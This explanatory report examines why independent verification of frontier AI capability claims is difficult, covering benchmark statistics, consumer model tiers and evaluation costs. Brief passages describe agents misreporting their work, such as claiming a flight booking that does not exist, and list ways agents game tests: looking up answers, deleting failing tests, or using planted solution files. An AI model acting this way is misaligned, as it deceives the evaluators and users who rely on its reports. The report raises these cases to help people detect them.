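# Why outsiders find it hard to verify claims about what frontier AI can do

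## What does a capability claim say, and what would confirm it?

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can or cannot do a specified kind of task under specified conditions. The companies that develop the most advanced systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make such claims with almost every release, for example that a new model writes software, proves theorems or finds security holes. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, but few of them can check them. A claim is independently verified when people the claimant does not control confirm it with evidence they gathered, or could gather, themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that this information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. Without those conditions,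 it is often unclear what the developer has claimed, let alone whether the claim is true.

### How a tester measures a model

This report concerns large language models, programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it. They read and write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability reached at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best results on a broad set of general tests, so a model can lose that status as others improve, even if it doesn't change.

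Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can download and run it. Developers of the strongest systems mostly keep the weights private, so outsiders use those models through a chat product or an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model on the provider's computers for a fee based on use.

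Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair faulty software. The tester picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, each task is a fault report from a public software project, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. A model on its own only produces text, so the tester puts it in a harness (also called a scaffold), software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the two repeat this until the work is finished or the budget runs out. A model that works in this loop is called an agent, and one complete attempt at one task is called a run.

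A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then scores the run. The score can depend on what the grader examines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company's engineers, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The guide also notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The score therefore reflects both, although announcements usually credit the model.

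Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark scores are inferences rather than direct measurements, because anyone who takes a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what being capable at the task means.

### What each kind of claim needs

A developer may claim that a system did something once (existence), that it succeeds in 60% of runs (rate), that it beats model B (comparison), that it cannot do something (inability), or that it did the work alone, in a stated time and at a stated cost (process). A single sentence often combines several of these claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

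One success confirms an existence claim, if the success is authentic. The tester has to rule out luck, which gives a right answer a quarter of the time on a question with four options, contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, and cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, lists shortcuts to look for, including searching for the answers online, deleting the tests the model fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Graders can also mark a real success as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, and this was scored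 as a failure. Someone can catch both kinds of error by reading the transcript and inspecting the outcome.

Confirming a claim about how often a model succeeds takes many runs, because the same model gives different outputs to the same input. The International Network warns that some variation persists even when the tester sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. If a model succeeds in 18 of 30 runs, its measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from a little over 40% to a little over 75%. With 600 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 57–63%.

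The claimant also has to say what the 60% is a percentage of. A system might succeed six times in ten on every task, or always succeed on six tasks in ten and never on the other four. Anthropic describes two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a system that succeeds in 60% of runs on some task, pass@3 is 94% and pass^3 is 22%. A developer could honestly announce either figure. Statisticians are also still refining the error bars. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology analyzed results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that a richer class of statistical model often estimates the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

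A comparison between two models is subject to the uncertainty in both scores. If each model is run 30 times, and model A succeeds in 60% of runs and model B in 50%, the gap is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points. Reducing that margin to ten points takes about 190 runs of each model, and every run costs money.

Running a test more times does not help if it favours one model for an irrelevant reason. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure for both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A prompt that works well for model A may work badly for model B, so the International Network asks testers always to hold the scoring constant but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to see the best each model can do. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's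 account of an Anthropic engineer's experience, describes a case where identical treatment gave a misleading result. A newer model scored well above its predecessor on database work. It tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer fixed the harness, much of the lead disappeared.

Process claims are the hardest to confirm from the finished product. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the proof doesn't show the failed attempts, any hints from a mathematician or the cost. Confirming those takes the full logs, with the model version, the settings and every human intervention, and normally only the developer has them. The alternative is for an outsider to run the process again and record what happens and what it costs. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, did this for the claim that AI agents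 can speed up AI research at a competitive price. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR entered six models in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked and found only random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The comparison with human cost relies on a figure of roughly $2,500 in working time per percent of speedup, which METR calls very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two human contributors and a model's own estimates.

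### Why failures settle less than successes

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A success is evidence of both, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

Part of the gap is plain statistics. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a single disaster, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule of thumb to them, the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 3/n. The derivation is short. If an event has probability p, the chance that it fails to occur n times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Set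 this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI system fails all 30 runs of a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail all 30 runs in about 4% of such tests. Three hundred straight failures lower the upper limit to 1%, and 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. Even a 0.1% success rate, which can look like inability, amounts to about a thousand successes over a million attempts by users.

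Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, so some of the zeros were very weak evidence that such injuries are rare.

The rule of three also gives a bound only for the setup tested. It assumes independent trials from one fixed process, so 30 failures with one prompt, one harness and one token budget don't show whether the model would succeed with a better prompt or a larger budget. Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes skill, and no tester can try them all. The task itself may also be broken, which Anthropic says is the most likely explanation when a frontier model fails it in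 every one of many runs. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. An agent could fail those tasks by saving a working script elsewhere, and more runs would not have corrected the error.

Developers and sceptics both make claims about what models cannot do. A sceptic may say that language models cannot do original research, and a developer may say that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws that outside reviewers find in safety arguments.

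Failures are some evidence that a model lacks a capability, and they count for more when the testers were skilled, had a large budget and tried many different approaches. Enough runs can confirm a bounded claim about a success rate, such as that a given model in a given harness solves a given set of tasks less than 1% of the time. No number of failures can confirm an unbounded claim that a model "cannot" do something, and a single authentic success refutes it.

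### Measuring, confirming and auditing

Evaluation, verification and auditing are different activities, though people who check claims use similar names for them. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. A laboratory that runs a benchmark on a new model has evaluated it, but has verified something only if it had a definite claim to compare the result with, such as a published score under published conditions. An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose concern safety and security, offer several levels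 of assurance and depend on access to non-public information. They cover a capability claim mainly where safety depends on it.

Checkers also differ in how much of the original test they keep. Repeating a test means running it again on the same model with the same setup. This exposes mistakes and fabrications in the original report, but it keeps any flaws in the test's design. Replicating a finding means looking for the same ability with a new setup, such as other tasks, another harness or different graders. If the ability shows up again, it did not depend on one tester's choices. Reproducing the system means rebuilding it from its training data and code, which is possible only if the developer has published both (a fully open model) and someone can pay for the computation. The meanings of these terms vary between documents. For example, the Frontier Model Forum uses "replication testing"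 for this kind of repetition, in which a developer's own tests are re-run, ideally with identical prompts and scoring.

Even repeating a developer's test requires a near-identical version of the model and a complete description of the original procedure, and the Forum concedes that both are often hard to get. Different providers may also serve the same model with different limits or at reduced numerical precision, so the International Network tells testers to look for the cause of any large discrepancy with the developer's score. A mismatch alone does not show that the developer's score was false. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

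### An example

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of good evaluation practice, found agreement that reporting is a weak point. It is easy to see why from a sentence of the kind that developers and journalists write all the time: "Our model completes day-long programming tasks." Anyone who wanted to confirm it would have to ask:

- Which model? The version in the test may be one that only the company's staff or selected customers can use.
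- In which harness? A reader also needs to know whether a person stepped in when the agent got stuck.
- On what budget? More tokens and more attempts generally raise the score, and the bill.
- Which tasks, and long by whose clock? METR's much-quoted "time horizon" counts the hours a human programmer would need, which may be far more or far fewer than the agent takes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that the tasks were well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, as much office work is not.
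- At what success rate? METR's charts usually show the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time, and the second figure is much shorter. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work that models manage far shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests. Those data come from the developers, so they need checking too.
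- Who judged the work? An automatic test and an experienced colleague can disagree. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest results, which, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), include longer and more open-ended tasks. One of them was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's own staff did the grading, and they considered none of the models' designs useful.

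## Why does trying a free chatbot say so little about the strongest systems?

The chatbot someone opens to check a claim about AI is often not the system the claim describes. OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in October 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026), so a great many people have a view of AI that comes from trying it. The system they tried may use a weaker or older model, have less time to think, or lack the harness that lets a model act. They may also have asked for a kind of work in which models have improved less. Any one of these five differences can be enough to turn a success into a failure.

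### Which model answers

OpenAI sells several models under one generation number. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna is the fastest and cheapest model, Terra is in the middle and Sol is the strongest. GPT-6 added Astra, a flagship above Sol. The user's plan determines which model answers in ChatGPT. The table combines OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* with its *ChatGPT release notes*, both as of the end of October 2026.

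| Plan | Usual model in chat | Most thinking available in chat | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | "Think" button (same model, more time) | None |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | High | Only in the Work and Codex tools |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | "Pro" level, which uses Astra | Chat, Work and Codex |

The two documents give different models for the first row. Three weeks after the release notes announced GPT-6 Luna for free users, the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. A free user who wanted to report a failed question would have had to guess which model had answered it.

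From 9 October 2026, Google also limited free users of its Gemini chatbot to Flash-Lite, the cheapest of three models, according to Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was then open only to governments and selected partners.

Few people pay for anything better than the free version. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), and about a billion weekly users in August, so roughly 5% of users paid. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* gives the same share for a slightly smaller audience. In the United States, the Bank of America Institute found from its customers' transactions that about 3% of households paid for AI in February 2026. That count misses people who use a paid version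 through an employer or a university.

Even the 5% overestimates the share who have used a strong model, because Go subscribers pay but get the same model as free users. According to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, OpenAI expected at the start of 2026 that the Go plan, at $8 a month in the US, would bring its total to 122 million consumer subscribers within the year. It also expected tens of millions of existing subscribers to downgrade to Go.

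When Luna became ChatGPT's free default in August 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* described the change as a restriction. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free model. The Decoder accepted this but kept its main point, that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models and that many of them don't realise it because they assume ChatGPT is a single system. Both are right, since the free product can improve every few months and people can still learn little about OpenAI's best system from using it.

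### How old the model is

A new product can run on an old model. On 10 April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. He inferred that it ran on a GPT-4o-generation model, about two years behind the newest. A model's statement about its own cutoff is weak evidence, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* had reported in November 2025 that voice ran on a different model from text chat, which is consistent with his inference. Willison thought this would surprise people, because it feels as if the AI you can talk to should be the smartest.

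That gap has since narrowed. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI replaced the voice model with GPT-Live, which holds the conversation and passes hard questions to a stronger model in the background. Willison (2026), who had mostly stopped using voice mode, found the new version very impressive. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. Free users got a smaller version, which passes hard questions to a fast model rather than one that reasons at length. Anyone who tried voice mode in the spring and gave up on it was judging technology from 2024, with no indication of that in the app.

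A model's release date can differ even between two tabs of the same app. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for work and programming on 17 November 2026. Paying users began to get a version of Sol for ordinary chat six days later. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention free users or Go subscribers.

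### How long it may think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes for several minutes, before it answers. Developers let users or programs set how much of this the model does, a setting they call reasoning effort. More effort generally helps on hard problems but costs more.

Developers tend to publish the scores their models get at high effort settings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested all the models in its comparison at high effort, and disclosed in a note on method that this was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might get. A user who saw those scores and then tried the free app was at the low end of that range.

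Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and few did. Willison (2025) recorded figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave on 10 August 2025. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% after the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. So on a typical day before the launch, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, did not use the models OpenAI was proudest of.

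The rise came with an automatic switcher, which sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. According to 9to5Mac (2025), the switcher was down for much of GPT-5's launch day, and Altman said this may have made the model look less capable than it was. People who judged GPT-5 that day were partly judging a routing fault. OpenAI removed the switcher for free and Go users in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder suggested that, besides cost, a reason was that most users don't want to wait several minutes for an answer. The "Think" button of August 2026 gave free users some control back, but it only gives Luna more time. Altman's figures predate both changes.

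### What the model can work with

By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT had three modes. Chat answers questions. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explains that Work can use a person's files and connected apps to research a subject and produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Codex is for software development. In its cloud version, each task gets a separate workspace with the project's code and tools, where the agent can keep working while the user's computer is asleep.

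Someone might use Chat to check the claim that a model completes day-long programming tasks. They ask for a program, copy the code, run it, and paste the error message back. Most people would stop after three or four rounds because the process is tiring. In Codex, which is from the same company, the agent runs and corrects the code itself and may go through hundreds of rounds, so the two tests have little in common.

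Different versions of a model sometimes share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) specifies that this version is available only in Chat, while Work and Codex kept the existing one. A subscriber who selected "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Chat to check a coding score was therefore using a different model from the one Codex ran under that name.

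Free accounts still give people some access to agents. OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex for free and Go users, so someone without a subscription can learn more about agents by giving Codex a small programming problem than by asking questions in Chat.

### What people ask it to do

On 9 April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later directed AI at Tesla, posted a short essay on X about a growing gap between two groups' understanding of AI. The first group had tried free ChatGPT, often the year before, or had watched clips of voice mode fumbling a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and they laughed at it. The second group paid for agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had seen an agent work for an hour and restructure an entire code base, or find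 and exploit security holes, and they took AI far more seriously. Karpathy thought both groups were accurately describing what they had seen.

Karpathy also argued that someone could pay $200 a month and still miss most of the recent progress, because it was concentrated in technical fields, though his post is often read as advice to buy a subscription. One reason is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successes, so developers need an automatic way to tell successes from failures thousands of times over. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum is right, but it can't reliably check whether a letter of condolence is any good. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* traces the idea to an earlier essay, in which Karpathy argued that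 the easier a job is to verify, the easier it is to automate. His other reason was that businesses pay well for programming, so developers put most of their people on it.

Some of OpenAI's own figures show only a small difference between its free and paid models on factual questions. In August 2026 the company tested its models on financial, medical and legal questions that call for factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna, the free model, and 68% less common with Sol, the paid one, than with the previous free model. A subscriber who asked only questions like these could reasonably doubt that the paid model was worth the money. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the figures, and The Decoder found an obvious gap between the tiers in its own testing.

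Karpathy may have overstated how much developers neglect everyday use. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on an internal test of image understanding in ordinary chat, compared with 47.4% for GPT-6, and that it followed especially difficult instructions in 78.1% of cases, compared with 62.5%. These results also come from the company itself.

Karpathy's argument is weaker where it describes people. He inferred the two groups from what he saw in his own feed, and the figures on subscriptions and reasoning models measure only what people use, not what they believe. The enthusiasts are also a selected group, because programmers who had success with an agent have a reason to keep paying and to post about it, while those who didn't have probably cancelled.

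### What a demonstration proves

People who don't test AI themselves see results that someone else chose to show. Companies pick successes for their launch videos. In its August announcement, OpenAI printed an older model's answer and a new model's answer to a question about whether a cyclist in San Francisco would get wet, and declared the new answer stronger. Viral clips tend to show failures, because people rarely share a video of a chatbot giving correct directions to a car wash.

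Suppose a system succeeds in 20% of its runs at some task, and someone runs it ten times. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.2^{10} \approx 0.9999999$$

So the company will usually get its video of a success, and a critic with the same ten runs will almost certainly get a blunder. If the system succeeded in 80% of runs, the two probabilities would be swapped. Either way, ten runs have about an 89% chance of including both a success and a failure, so a viewer who has seen one clip of each can't tell from them whether the success rate is 20% or 80%.

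If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week and one answer in a thousand were absurd, there would be 1.2 million absurd answers every week. At least a few would probably be funny enough to be shared widely.

An authentic clip can still show that a system did something at least once, or refute a claim that it never makes some mistake. To estimate how often either happens, a viewer needs to know how many attempts there were and who chose among them. Evidence of a mistake may also go out of date quickly. While testing GPT-Live before its release, Willison found that it interrupted him to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes. He reported this to OpenAI, and it soon happened less often.

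### "You used the wrong model"

Trying a free chatbot is still good evidence about ordinary use, which is what most people want to know about. Someone deciding whether to rely on free ChatGPT for a question about tenancy law should test it on tenancy questions they already know the answers to. If it gets those wrong, it doesn't help that Astra might have got them right. Kirby Plessas, who told Michigan Public that she pays for two chatbots, thinks free AI is good enough for most people, and she may well be right when the task is planning a party.

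Developers also contribute to the confusion their defenders complain about. OpenAI announced its October release as GPT-6 for everyone, but gave free users Luna. A free user who is disappointed by Luna has fairly tested what OpenAI announced.

The reply "you used the wrong model" is often true, but similar replies can excuse any failure. If the tester used the right model, a defender can say the effort setting was too low. If the effort was high, the defender can blame the prompt or the lack of a harness. If all of that was in order, the defender can point to a newer version. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026. When someone can always find another excuse, no evidence can count against their claim.

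The solution is to agree on the conditions before the test. Suppose an enthusiast says that an agent can repair faults in a shop's stock-keeping software, and a sceptic doubts it. They record the model, its version, the effort level and the harness. They choose twenty faults that the shop's programmers have already repaired, and agree to run the agent three times on each and judge the repairs by the software's existing tests. The enthusiast predicts at least 40 passes out of 60. If only 15 runs pass, the prediction has failed. The enthusiast may answer that Astra would have done better. That may be true, but it is a new claim about a different system and needs its own prediction. Likewise, if 50 runs pass, the sceptic cannot then object that the faults were easy, because both sides agreed on them beforehand.

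If a developer has published the conditions behind a claim, a tester should start from those, because the developer can't easily disown them later. Keeping to them in a consumer app takes some care. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, so a long test can start with one model and finish with another.

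## What does a serious hands-on test cost?

A tester who wants firm control over the conditions can send the tasks to the model through an API instead of the consumer app, but the API charges for every token. Running each of the shop's twenty faults three times could cost about $3,400 at the prices assumed below, and the result would hold only for that shop's software. A broader claim needs more tasks and often longer runs. The tester also has to pay for the computers the agent works on, grading, staff, and human experts to compare the agent with.

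### Paying for tokens

A single run to repair one fault can take 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. Most of that is rereading, because the model retains nothing between steps and the harness has to send it the whole record of the run every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. By then it has read about 5 million tokens in total, although the record is 100,000 tokens long.

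Suppose the tester has 50 tasks, runs the agent five times on each and allows 10 million tokens a run. Nine tenths of the tokens are input, which the model reads, and the rest are output, which it writes. If the provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a run costs $36 for input and $20 for output, or $56 in all. The 250 runs cost $14,000. At 50 million tokens a run, they cost $70,000.

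These figures leave out the discount that providers give on text they have recently processed and kept in a cache, which matters because an agent rereads the same text constantly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal one. If nine tenths of the input were cached, the $14,000 test would cost about $6,700.

Actual costs can be even lower. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, compared with $280 in the worked example. The example assumes that every run uses its whole allowance, but a run can end as soon as the agent succeeds. Caching and cheaper models may account for the rest of the difference.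 The $70,000 figure is therefore closer to a maximum than a forecast, though AISI adds that the total is still large when there are many tasks and repeats.

The best public record of what a broad test costs is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, calculated in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) that running everything eight times, to show how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

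Even the $40,000 test was fairly shallow. The average run cost less than $2 and used about 115,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the allowance in the worked example. Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that the team used at most two harnesses per benchmark and ran each combination of model and harness once.

Prices also vary between models. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A million output tokens cost $75 and $0.40, respectively. The 250 runs in the worked example would cost $52,500 with Opus and $325 with Flash. The table gives Hugging Face's figures for a single evaluation, in which one agent attempts every task in the benchmark. Price differences between models are one reason its ranges are so wide.

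| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repair 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that take web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

An expensive test doesn't guarantee a high score. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 to run and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. Someone who could afford only one of those evaluations might have badly misjudged what agents could do.

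### Computers, graders and staff

An agent that writes and runs code needs a computer where it can break things safely. Kapoor and colleagues rented hundreds of virtual machines at a time, which cut an evaluation from weeks to hours. Some tasks also need expensive chips. In MLE-bench, the agent trains machine-learning models for 24 hours per competition, so a single evaluation takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor. Hugging Face prices that processor time at $2,700, about half the total cost of the evaluation, and using a cheaper language model would not reduce it.

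Grading is cheap when a program can do it, for example by running tests on software. It costs more on PaperBench, where the grader checks 8,316 criteria across twenty papers. Grading with OpenAI's small o3-mini model costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all twenty. Using the stronger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, twice the cost of the agent's own model use. OpenAI also made a version of PaperBench that many more groups could afford. It grades the agent's code without running it, which cuts the total cost of the test to about $4,200 but can't confirm that the code produces the paper's results.

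Someone then has to make all of this work together. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built a shared system, connecting a single benchmark could take one person a week. A change to OpenAI's API broke several of their harnesses. After spending a significant sum on one set of customer-service tests, they found that data had leaked into the harness and had to discard the results. A realistic budget allows for some unusable runs.

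### How much certainty 250 runs buy

Suppose the agent in the worked example scores 60%. With one run on each of the 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.136$$

or about 14 percentage points. The agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

It seems natural that five runs per task would shrink the margin a good deal, but they may not. Part of the error comes from luck within each task, and repeats average that out. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, because another 50 might have been easier or harder, and running the same 50 again does nothing about that. With n tasks and k runs on each, the margin is

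$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}}$$

where B measures how much the success rate varies between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. For a score of 60%, B and W add up to 0.24. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, W is zero and the margin stays at 14 points however often the tester repeats them. If it has the same 60% chance on every task, B is zero and five runs cut the margin to 6 points. If B and W are equal, five runs cut it to between 10 and 11 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below 9.6.

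A figure from Hugging Face suggests how large B can be. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would do that less than 2% of the time. The tested agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which is when repeats help least.

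The money may therefore be better spent on more tasks. At $56 a run, running 200 tasks once each would cost $11,200, less than the original plan, and the margin of error would be about 7 points. But someone would have to write and check another 150 tasks. Repeated runs are still essential for finding out whether an agent succeeds reliably, or whether it ever succeeds at something very hard. They are also enough if the claim concerns only the original 50 tasks, because then the choice of tasks is not a source of error.

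### A score is one point on a curve

The token allowance affects the score as well as the bill. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* argued that capability on a set of tasks is a curve that plots the share of tasks solved against test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model may use while it works on a task, which AISI counts in tokens. A tester who ends every run at a fixed limit measures one point on the curve. If the curve is still rising there, the score is only a lower bound on capability.

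AISI tested agents with different token limits on security puzzles in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated that the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million, without any retraining. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so the measured speed of progress also depended on the limit. Over the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

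A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. Across its own tasks and METR's, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task takes a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Results varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for security and software. For example, AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

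An agent that runs out of tokens scores zero, just like an agent that had no idea what to do, so a cheap test tends to underestimate what agents can do. If an agent fails a week-long job on a budget of 2 million tokens, the tester has learned very little about whether it could do the job with a larger budget.

Finding a model's highest success rate can be very expensive. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token allowance added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million tokens to 50 million takes between four and five doublings and multiplies the maximum bill by 25. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. At the prices in the worked example, a single such attempt would cost $5,600. Researchers who allow long runs therefore tend to test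 fewer tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens per task and five sessions on each, and its computing budget covered only fourteen problems.

How much a cheap test understates a model's ability depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the July findings, reports results with compute limits well above those testers normally use. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They barely changed on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, or on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations.

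On SWE-Bench Pro, programming agents made most of their improvement within the limit testers already allow, which is up to about 16 million tokens. But on HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The larger gains are also less certain than they look. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15 points with this feedback and 8 without it. A user asking a question nobody has answered would not have this feedback.

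By contrast, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that their performance levelled out as runs got longer. It left out methods that condense the earlier part of a run into a summary, but AISI used such a method, so part of the disagreement may come from the setup. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons.

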